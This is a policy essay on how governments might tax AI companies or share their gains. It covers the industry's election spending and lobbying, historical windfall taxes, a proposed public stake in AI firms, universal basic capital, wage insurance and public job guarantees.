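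Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who proposed an AI dividend. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary, mainly because of his work on AI regulation, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's views.

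After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a few days before the general election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in that election. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

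The networks' high success rates in the primaries are misleading. CNBC reported at one point that 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries and two had yet to compete. But a group can have a nearly perfect record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks have imitated. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

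Donations to safe candidates may still buy goodwill. The election tracker Citation Needed lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who lead the two parties in the House. Neither needed the money to keep his seat. If such donations make a legislator more willing to take a call about a tax exemption, the effect won't appear in election results.

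Lobbying is probably more effective than campaign money for shaping a tax, because an exemption may need only a few words in a long bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These sums are small for such companies, since Nvidia alone earned $7.5 million about every 15 minutes that quarter.

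### How billionaires defeated a tax in California

The closest recent test of whether political spending can defeat a tax was in California, though that tax was on personal wealth, not AI companies. Proposition 40 would have taxed billionaires once, at 5 percent of their net worth. The health care union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, and voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

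The opponents spent about 0.4 cents for each dollar of tax at stake. If passage had guaranteed the full $100 billion, their spending would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of passage by only 0.4 percentage points. Companies facing a large AI tax would have a similar reason to spend heavily.

Money may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax, as did allies of his party, including the state's largest teachers' union. In other races on the same day, billionaires spent heavily and lost. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate in Texas was among those defeated. But voters may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar tax than about a candidate from a party they already dislike.

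The billionaires also limited future taxes. They put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot and gave $159 million to support it. It bans new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, financial assets and intellectual property (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The campaign told voters the measure would protect their pensions and retirement accounts. Proposition 42 passed narrowly.

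Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, reported that rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its money earlier in the year on gathering signatures. It then had little left to answer attack ads claiming that a tax on billionaires would lead to taxes on ordinary people's savings.

Proposition 42 matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California. The state can still tax income and sales, but a yearly state tax on the value of an AI model or of a founder's shares now looks very difficult to impose. Congress could pass a federal one.

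### Investment that governments want

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on equipment, buildings and other capital in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. A government that taxes them heavily risks losing some of that investment.

The national economy has less to lose than this total suggests. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, that building data centers had so far raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3 percent, or a little under $100 billion. The effect is small because most of the money pays for imports. He put the gain at about 0.6 percent when he included the stock market boom that came with the construction. The stock market may give the companies as much political protection as the construction does, since many voters hold shares in their retirement accounts.

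A threat to leave can work even when it is a bluff. Suppose a company expects a data center to earn 15 percent a year but would build it for a return as low as 10 percent. A tax that reduced the return to 12 percent wouldn't stop the project. But officials don't know that 10 percent is enough, and the company can tell them it needs 14. If a neighboring state offers an exemption, they may offer one too rather than risk losing the project.

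More than 30 US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, partly because a state without an exemption could lose projects to states that have one. Each state might be better off if none offered an exemption. These exemptions are the clearest evidence that investment gives companies power over the tax base.

However, a threat to withhold investment only works if people want the investment. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. National governments may still want the investment, but local officials now have reason to tax a data center or refuse it.

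### Governments as customers

Governments also depend on AI companies for services. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI models to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. An agency that has trained its staff and rebuilt its systems around a product can't easily stop using it. Officials who rely on a company every day are likely to hear its views on taxes.

AI companies could also use the rivalry with China to argue against taxes. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the US could lose the AI race if American companies weren't free to train models on copyrighted material, and companies could make the same argument about a tax that slowed them down. But the rivalry can also hurt them. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, costing Nvidia billions of dollars in revenue.

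Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far a government can go against a leading company. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1 in September. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

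Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* mentions another case, in which government directives forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline. The state clearly has some power, even over one of the world's most valuable companies.

But punishing one supplier is easier than taxing all of them. A government that stops buying from one of its three suppliers can switch to the other two. A tax would fall on all three and give them a reason to oppose it together. Both actions against Anthropic also came from the executive branch, while a tax needs a majority in Congress.

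### Who knows enough to write the rules?

To design a token tax, officials need to know how many tokens companies sell, to whom and at what cost. They also have to decide how to define a token, since companies can change how their systems divide up text. If a new system split the same document into half as many tokens, a fixed tax per token would raise half as much. Most of the people who understand these details best work for the companies.

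The companies also supply much of the research that governments would use. The payroll study of young workers used Anthropic's records, and Anthropic's economists helped produce the scenarios for 2030. A company that chooses which records to release influences which questions researchers can answer. This doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and some of them are awkward for AI companies.

Legislators can do more about this than about the other sources of power. They can require companies to report their sales and computing use, and tax authorities already have the right to inspect their accounts. Governments would still have to hire people who can understand the reports, in competition with companies that pay far more.

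### Is it easier to pass the tax early?

Supporters of early taxes argue that waiting favors the companies. A profits tax would cost most AI companies little today, but it looks unnecessary while unemployment is low. By the time mass displacement makes the need obvious, the companies may have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on resisting. Their workers and customers may also depend on them more, and people without jobs may have lost much of their bargaining power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly warn that Congress has a limited time to act, which private deals between companies and the president could cut short.

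A legislature could pass a tax now that starts only if AI profits or unemployment reach a certain level. AI companies would have less reason to fight a tax they might never have to pay. But a later legislature could repeal it before it starts. In 2010, Congress passed a tax on expensive health insurance plans that was due to begin in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

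The history of windfall taxes, or taxes on unusually high profits, is more encouraging for people who would wait to tax AI companies, because governments usually passed these taxes when companies were already making a lot of money.

| Tax | Top rate | Amount raised | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war and excess profits taxes, 1918 | 80% | $2.5 billion | About 3% |
| US oil windfall tax, 1980 to 1988 | 70% | $80 billion in total | About 0.2% a year |
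| British utilities tax, 1997 | 23% | £5.2 billion, once | About 0.6% |
| British energy profits levy, 2023–24 | 35% | £3.6 billion | About 0.1% |

In 1918, the US government needed steel, ships and weapons for World War I, and it taxed the companies that made them at up to 80 percent. A government can therefore tax an industry even when it depends on that industry. The tax raised nearly four times as much as the ordinary corporate income tax. As a share of the economy, its revenue was slightly more than the net cost of Santens's poverty-line basic income. But with the war over, Congress ended the tax after 1921, and a basic income would need the money every year.

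Britain's 1997 tax on privatized utilities was unusually hard to avoid because it was based on profits the companies had already reported and so couldn't move abroad. The government had sold its water, electricity and other utilities to investors at prices that later seemed too low. The Labour Party promised to tax the difference, won a landslide and passed the tax within months. To estimate what a company had really been worth, the government multiplied its average yearly profit in the first four years after the sale by 9. It then took 23 percent of the amount above the sale price. A company that was sold for £1 billion and earned £200 million a year was worth £1.8 billion by this method, so it owed 23 percent of £800 million, or £184 million.

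A similar tax on AI companies might raise a large sum once, but if investors expected the government to repeat it, they would treat it as a tax on all future success. AI companies also didn't buy their main assets from the state at a low price, though people who think the companies took the public's writing and images without paying might see a parallel.

Exemptions can weaken a tax, as they did with Britain's 2022 energy levy. After Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared, the government introduced a 25 percent levy on the profits of North Sea oil and gas producers. But each £100 of new investment reduced the profit subject to the levy by £180. In October 2022, Shell said it had not yet paid any of the levy because it had invested so much. The companies' early success in paying less didn't last, because the government later raised the rate to 38 percent and abolished the main investment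 allowance.

An allowance like this could reduce a company's tax on AI profits to zero. If a company had $30 billion left after running costs and spent $17 billion of it on chips, it could deduct $30.6 billion and pay nothing. Governments that want both investment and revenue would be tempted to offer such an allowance.

Windfall taxes can also raise less than expected because the windfall disappears. Forecasters expected the US oil tax to raise $393 billion, but oil prices fell and it raised about a fifth of that. A government that based a basic income on forecasts of AI profits would take the same risk.

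These cases weaken the claim that governments have to act early. Governments passed these taxes because profits were visibly high and voters were angry, and both could happen with AI. But oil fields and water pipes can't leave the country, and none of these industries could replace most of the workforce. The argument for acting early is strongest if AI companies eventually become more powerful than any earlier industry. A government that fears this could pass a small tax now and set up the system to collect it, so that a later legislature would only have to raise the rate.

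### Companies that disagree, and companies that ask for taxes

AI companies have different interests. For now, a tax on profits would hurt Nvidia more, and a tax on revenue would hurt Anthropic more. A tax on computing power would be worse for companies that train large models than for businesses that use them. Legislators could use these divisions to find allies for almost any version of the tax. The danger is that each company instead wins an exemption for itself.

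The split between the two election networks shows that such rivalry can prevent any company from dominating. In June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little in return for their election spending. But the networks disagree about safety rules, and they might not also split over a tax that threatened both.

Some AI company leaders have asked for taxes. Amodei, for example, told billionaires to support a good version before they got a bad one, which is an argument for shaping a tax instead of stopping it. He may be sincere, and the good version might be better for everyone. But a company that supports taxes in general, without settling on a rate or base, hasn't yet agreed to pay anything. Legislators could test its commitment by asking it to endorse a specific bill.

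In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. Altman met with Sanders and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with 50 percent. Altman and President Trump then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary plan instead, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose research inspired the bill. They expect such a plan to give the public nonvoting shares or a contract that a later administration could cancel. They have an interest in their own proposal, but they are right that a voluntary plan, unlike a tax, lets the company help decide how much it pays.

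Public opinion favors taxing AI. Sanders's 50 percent is far more than most governments would consider, but in one survey 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand over that much stock (Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). A larger survey gave 56,000 people short arguments for and against economic policies. Of the 79 policies covered, 61 had more supporters than opponents, according to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Policies that made AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause were popular. Job training and similar measures had more support than taxes, though CSAIP notes that people were less familiar with the tax proposals.

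People in that survey saw one short argument on each side, but in California the opponents of the billionaire tax had more than ten times as much money as its supporters. They used it to persuade people with ordinary savings that they would be taxed next. An AI tax would be easier to defend against such a campaign if it clearly exempted pensions and small businesses from the start and voters already knew what they would get from it.

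## Would public ownership, wage insurance or job guarantees work better?

Governments that doubt they can tax AI profits every year can instead make the public an owner of AI companies, or help people stay in paid work rather than replace their wages. Like a basic income, either policy has to pay enough, reach the people who lose from AI, have a source of funding, and survive a later government that would rather cancel it.

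### A tax paid in shares

Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in new shares. Its targets include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $1,000 each. It pays the tax by issuing another billion shares to a public fund, without spending any cash. Because the company is worth no more than before, each share drops to $500. The public now owns $500 billion in stock, and existing shareholders have lost half the value of their holdings.

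A tax like this avoids several difficulties of taxing AI companies. A company can pay it even when it makes a loss. Officials don't have to estimate what the company is worth, because half the shares are worth half the company at any price. Profit shifting matters much less, since a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on profits in Ireland or Bermuda as well as in California.

The tax might not survive in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The ruling supports collecting taxes in something other than cash, but that tax was far smaller than one that takes half of a trillion-dollar company. Opponents would probably call the tax a seizure of property that requires compensation. They might also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to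 divide among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe it as an excise tax, which has no such requirement.

Investors would also have to believe that the tax would happen only once. If they expected the government to take half of the next successful industry too, a startup would need to look twice as promising to attract the same money.

### What a $7 trillion stake would pay

Bearer-Friend and Polcz value the public's stake at about $7 trillion. If the stake paid 4 percent a year, the fund would receive $280 billion annually, or about $820 for each of 340 million US residents. That is less than a tenth of the $12,000 a year that Andrew Yang proposed for each adult. A fund would need about $80 trillion to pay for Yang's plan at the same rate.

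Even the $820 is optimistic for now. If a half share is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion, and paying 4 percent to all their shareholders would take $560 billion a year, more than twice Nvidia's current profit. The $14 trillion is also eight or nine times what investors expected Anthropic to be worth before its shares began trading, so the estimate seems to include much larger companies that do many things besides AI. Gioino reports that Sanders recognizes the complications of owning a large part of such companies.

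If the companies paid no dividends, the fund could sell shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the stake is large enough that the fund could do this regularly without losing any influence. But if it sold 4 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 33 percent in ten years, and it could no longer block a decision by itself.

A public stake is attractive mainly because it would pay more if AI became far more profitable. If all the extra output in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists became profit for AI companies and half of that profit belonged to the public, each resident would get about $16,000 before tax, roughly the poverty-line payment. But a fund that owned only AI companies would miss any gains that went to the firms that use AI and to their customers.

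OpenAI left open how to finance the public wealth fund it proposed in April, which is the hard part. A $1 trillion fund that earned 4 percent would pay each resident about $118 a year. If taxes supplied the $1 trillion, the fund would depend on the same tax base as a basic income. If AI companies contributed voluntarily, they would decide how large it became.

### A regulator that profits from AI

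Critics at the Cato Institute object to the Sanders plan because a government that owns much of an industry is no longer a neutral regulator of it. The government now collects 21 percent of an AI company's profit in tax, so a safety rule that reduced the profit by $10 billion would cost the government $2.1 billion. If the government also owned half of the company, it would have a claim on 60.5 percent of the profit, and the same rule would cost it about $6 billion. A government that sent the money to voters as dividends would find it even harder to approve the rule.

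On the other hand, the plan would give the fund voting rights and seats on company boards, which it could use to stop decisions that harm the public. Whether it did so would depend on who ran it. Under the bill, an independent, bipartisan commission like the Federal Reserve would hold the stake. The commission might protect the shares, but legislators could still spend the returns on something else, as Alaska's legislators have.

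Public ownership of private companies is no longer unusual in the United States. By Cato's count, which others dispute, the Trump administration has taken stakes in 20 of them, including the chip maker Intel. None of these stakes has yet led to payments to citizens.

### Giving people their own shares

Universal basic capital gives each person a stake in income-producing assets, such as shares, instead of or alongside cash. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, recommend it as a way to share prosperity if wages no longer do. It is also a kind of insurance, because someone who owns part of the AI industry gains from the technology that may take their job.

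*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals like these by how much control they give people over capital. People who receive a basic income have only their votes in elections. A public fund also gives the government votes as a shareholder, and the fund receives dividends wherever the company moves. People who own shares themselves don't need the government to pass the dividends on.

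Trammell and Ho also go further and imagine giving each citizen a "kill switch" for some piece of valuable equipment, so that people could shut down machines as strikers now withhold their labor. They acknowledge that this would be immensely risky if done badly, but the idea shows what would be needed to replace the bargaining power that comes from work.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide shares instead of leaving people to buy them with their basic income: people may save too little, a few owners with most of the capital could endanger everyone else, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

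Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate personal shares, because otherwise the shares would stop reducing inequality. Russia's experience in the 1990s supports this. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with the most valuable firms. But a ban on selling would hurt a laid-off programmer who has $50,000 in shares and is about to lose their house. Anthropic suggests a compromise in which people can withdraw money for retraining, relocation and similar costs.

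Anthropic wants to build on the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for newborns, eventually extend them to all working-age adults, and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, as the company itself says. An account has to hold $400,000 to pay $16,000 a year at 4 percent. A single deposit of $1,000 would take 89 years to reach that amount at an annual return of 7 percent, and 43 years at 15 percent. A government that wanted people to live on their shares within a decade would have to transfer something like half of the existing companies to them, and would face the same legal and political fight as Sanders.

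### Shares of compute and promises about profits

Sam Altman's idea of sharing out compute has a similar aim, but chips are a poor long-term asset. If AI hardware lost 30 percent of its value a year, $10,000 worth would be worth $2,400 after four years. A right to a fixed share of all computing capacity would be better because it would also cover the chips that companies bought as replacements, although the price of each unit of compute would fall as compute became plentiful.

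Access to compute can also help people earn money. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026) includes community access to compute in a plan that also supports retraining and new businesses. This access is valuable as long as a person with an AI can run a business better than the AI can alone.

Governments could also charge for compute before companies build it. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal in which countries cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits for them and pay the revenue to citizens. If a chip costs $30,000 to make and is worth $50,000 to an AI company, the company would pay up to $20,000 for a permit. Selling 10 million permits at that price would raise $200 billion, or about $590 per resident. Companies would find this harder to avoid than a profits tax, because they would need the permit before they had any profits to move. But the permits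 are valuable only because the cap keeps chips scarce, so a country that ignored the cap could attract the whole industry.

A windfall clause relies on companies instead of governments. Before anyone knows which company will succeed, a company promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. For example, it might promise half of any yearly profit above about $1.2 trillion, which is 1 percent of world output. Nvidia, with a yearly profit of $261 billion, would owe nothing. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $400 billion, which is about $1,200 for each American or $50 for each person in the world. A windfall clause could send money to countries that have displaced workers but no AI companies to tax.

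The promise is easy to make while such profits look unlikely, which also makes it hard to trust. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to escape, but the company's lawyers would help write it and could include exceptions.

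### Which policies reduce inequality as AI improves

Growiec and colleagues compare most of these policies in a single framework. Production needs physical capital *K*, which includes chips and robots, and it needs thinking, which can come from people (*H*) or from AI software (*AI*):

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Capital and thinking are complements, since a robot and its instructions accomplish nothing without each other. Income goes mainly to whichever input is scarce, so inequality depends on who owns that input. Ability to work is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated, and ownership of AI even more so.

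If AI remains a tool, human thinking stays scarce. AI companies may take a large share of income at first, but that share shrinks as AI becomes plentiful, and inequality falls back toward its earlier level. If AI fully automates only some essential tasks, inequality stays high for longer, but workers move to the remaining tasks and eventually earn good money. If AI can do every essential task, human thinking is no longer scarce, and neither is software, because anyone who has it can copy it. Chips and robots become the bottleneck, and their owners receive nearly all income.

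| Policy | AI is a tool or automates some tasks | AI automates all essential tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads both ownership and income | Largely determines how equal incomes are |
| Capital or compute tax, or permits, with equal payments | Spreads income but not ownership | Spreads income but not ownership |
| Consumption, land or energy tax, with equal payments | Spreads income, but less | Spreads income, but less |
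| Token tax, with equal payments | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades |

The token tax does worst because it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks. In the short run, though, it can reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since so few people own AI companies. Today's profits fit the prediction about hardware fairly well, since Nvidia earns far more than Anthropic. But if one company had a model no other company could match, software would be scarce, and a tax on hardware would miss most of the profit.

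Growiec and colleagues favor either universal basic capital or a basic income that rises with capital income. The two can produce the same incomes. For example, if one person gets $200,000 a year from capital and another gets nothing, a 50 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, leaves them with $150,000 and $50,000. They end up with the same amounts if the government instead puts half of the capital into two equal personal stakes, one for each person.

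Personal ownership stakes grow with the economy automatically, while a basic income keeps up only if legislators tie it to capital income and don't change the rule later. A yearly tax also gives owners a recurring reason to hide profits, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

The framework shows the direction of each effect but not how much money people would get or how far investment might fall, so it can't refute Albrecht's argument that capital taxes lower wages. Growiec and colleagues suggest that distributing shares could make heavy capital taxes unnecessary, which would reduce the incentive to move capital abroad. That seems right if investors expect no further transfers of shares, but repeated transfers would deter investment much as a tax does.

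Countries without AI companies need a different version of public ownership. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country. France could then demand shares from each company in proportion to the company's French sales. The United States would probably object at least as strongly as it does to digital services taxes.

### Insuring wages

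Unlike these ownership plans, wage insurance pays displaced workers more than it pays people who kept their jobs. The United States used to offer it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. According to Dynan and colleagues, it paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years.

A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year on these terms, but would gain nothing from the poverty-line basic income with its 50 percent tax. Because wage insurance pays only people who have taken a new job, it also gives displaced workers a reason to accept one quickly, perhaps before a better one comes along.

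Eligibility for the American wage insurance program substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run, but long-run earnings were not notably different, according to Dynan and colleagues. Anthropic cites evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue, but notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less favorable. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that earlier programs for displaced workers did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. Their criticism applies more to general retraining than to wage insurance, and Dynan and colleagues report that retraining programs that screen applicants and prepare them for jobs in demand locally have produced large and lasting gains in pay.

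Several groups now want wage insurance or something similar for the AI era. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would combine federal wage insurance with a national minimum for unemployment benefits. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* also relies on insurance to protect workers from disruption.

Wage insurance can be affordable because it pays only people whose pay falls, and only for a limited time. McKinsey estimated that about 11 million Americans may need a different kind of job over the next decade. If every one of them took a $20,000 pay cut, covering half of it for two years would cost $220 billion, or $22 billion a year over the decade. That is less than half of the $55 billion that an extra 21 percent tax on Nvidia's profits would raise.

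Wage insurance today doesn't cover graduates who can't get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

It is hard to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, so Dynan and colleagues suggest covering people who lost jobs for broader structural reasons, which officials could identify from mass layoffs or falling employment in an occupation. This would cost more but require much less guesswork.

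Insurance works only when most people aren't claiming. Suppose 100 workers split the cost of paying $25,000 a year to each member who loses a job. If 4 are out of work, the other 96 pay about $1,040 each, but if 40 are out of work, the other 60 pay about $16,700 each. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* raises the same concern about existing programs, and adds that people from an industry that has vanished can't wait for hiring to recover. Taxes on capital could replace the missing contributions, but the insurance would then depend on AI profits, as a basic income would.

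Wage insurance is also easy to take away. Congress let the American program lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 30, 2022 can receive its benefits. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. People who lost their jobs would then stay in contact with an organization that could defend the benefits, though a union loses much of its strength if its members have no jobs and so cannot strike.

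### Paying employers to keep people

Governments could also try to prevent the layoffs. Anthropic proposes tax credits over several years for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles. But a credit also rewards employers for workers they would have kept anyway. The support firm, for example, planned to keep 50 of its 100 employees. If a credit of $15,000 per retained worker led it to keep 60, the government would pay $900,000 to save 10 jobs, or $90,000 for each job that pays $40,000. Requiring different roles would reduce this waste, but it would encourage firms to rename existing jobs to qualify. Anthropic warns of fraud and of propping up unproductive companies.

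A simpler way to favor workers is to make all of them cheaper to employ. Dynan and colleagues note that eliminating payroll taxes would cut labor costs by roughly 15 percent. That could save a job when a person costs 10 percent more than the AI, but not the $100,000 job in the earlier example, which AI could do for $20,000. The government would also lose $1.8 trillion a year in revenue.

### Public jobs

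Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should create the jobs themselves. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he argues that there is plenty of useful work that nobody pays for. He points to 8 million pupils in schools without a counselor, and to a shortage of skilled assistants for people with disabilities. About 40 percent of these assistants leave their jobs within a year. Many people also want a human in these jobs, so AI might be slower to replace the workers who do them.

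Sperling estimates that 20 million such jobs would cost $75,000 each, or $1.5 trillion a year, and compares this with more than $3 trillion for Yang's basic income. The comparison isn't quite fair because it uses the gross cost of the basic income. The net cost of the poverty-line version is about $784 billion, roughly half the cost of the jobs. But the jobs would produce something, and the workers would pay tax on their wages.

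A public job does more than a basic income for someone who has lost a job. It pays a wage, can be offered to graduates who haven't found work, and provides routine and company, which a check doesn't. In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) argue for national service as a first job for young people. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which work improved well-being more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. In a survey they describe, 39 percent of Americans said they would prefer guaranteed jobs if robots and AI did almost all paid work, and 31 percent said they would prefer a basic income.

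The New Deal is the main American precedent. In 1933, with unemployment at 24.9 percent, President Franklin Roosevelt chose public works over checks, even though his aides told him checks could be much cheaper. *On AI* (Sperling 2026) cites recent research finding that men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of the programs, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lifetimes. Congress ended the programs during World War II, when there were jobs for nearly everyone.

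Sperling also argues that full employment helps people with private jobs, because employers have to compete for workers. Public jobs could preserve some of the bargaining power that a basic income can't, because families would notice the same day if caregivers and teaching assistants went on strike.

The hardest choice is how much to pay. Even if a fifth of the $75,000 went on benefits and management, the worker would earn $60,000, twice as much as the retail worker on $30,000. Millions of people who hadn't lost their jobs would apply. The government would have to either break the guarantee by turning some of them away or pay for many more than 20 million jobs. If it paid only $30,000, far fewer people would leave private jobs, but a programmer who used to earn $130,000 would get little help. The programmer might also be bad at caring for people with dementia, and the patients would suffer.

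A smaller version would avoid some of this. Edwards (2026) suggests letting unemployed workers choose public employment instead of benefits, starting with programs such as AmeriCorps, the national service agency. She thinks health insurance is the biggest obstacle to helping people through long unemployment. Workers who lose their jobs can often keep their old plan only by paying both the employer's share and their own, which quickly uses up any benefit they get.

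### Matching the measure to the job losses

| Measure | When it works | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced people find new jobs at lower pay | There are few new jobs, or the losers never had one |
| Retention credits | Employers need time to reorganize around AI | Employers have no useful work left for people |
| Public jobs | Private jobs are scarce but people can still do valuable work | AI does care and teaching too, and people accept it |
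| Public fund | AI companies become enormously profitable | The gains go to customers or to other firms |
| Universal basic capital | Capital earns most income and people already own large stakes | Job losses arrive before the stakes have grown |

Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. Anthropic expects to phase out several of its early proposals if human labor loses most of its value, because they tie people's income to jobs that may not exist. A retention credit, for example, would pay companies to keep people doing work that AI did better. *Resilient by Design* proposes two tiers of support to cover both kinds of shock. One extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, and the other guarantees an income if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

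The first tier of such a plan is feasible now. A government with $55 billion from Nvidia's profits could spend $22 billion a year on wage insurance and use the rest to fund about 440,000 of Sperling's jobs. By comparison, the $150 million that Anthropic promised in June for a national fellowship program would pay for 2,000 of those jobs for a year. The income guarantee is much harder to prepare, because the government would have to spend decades building up the shares that might fund it or fight their current owners for them.
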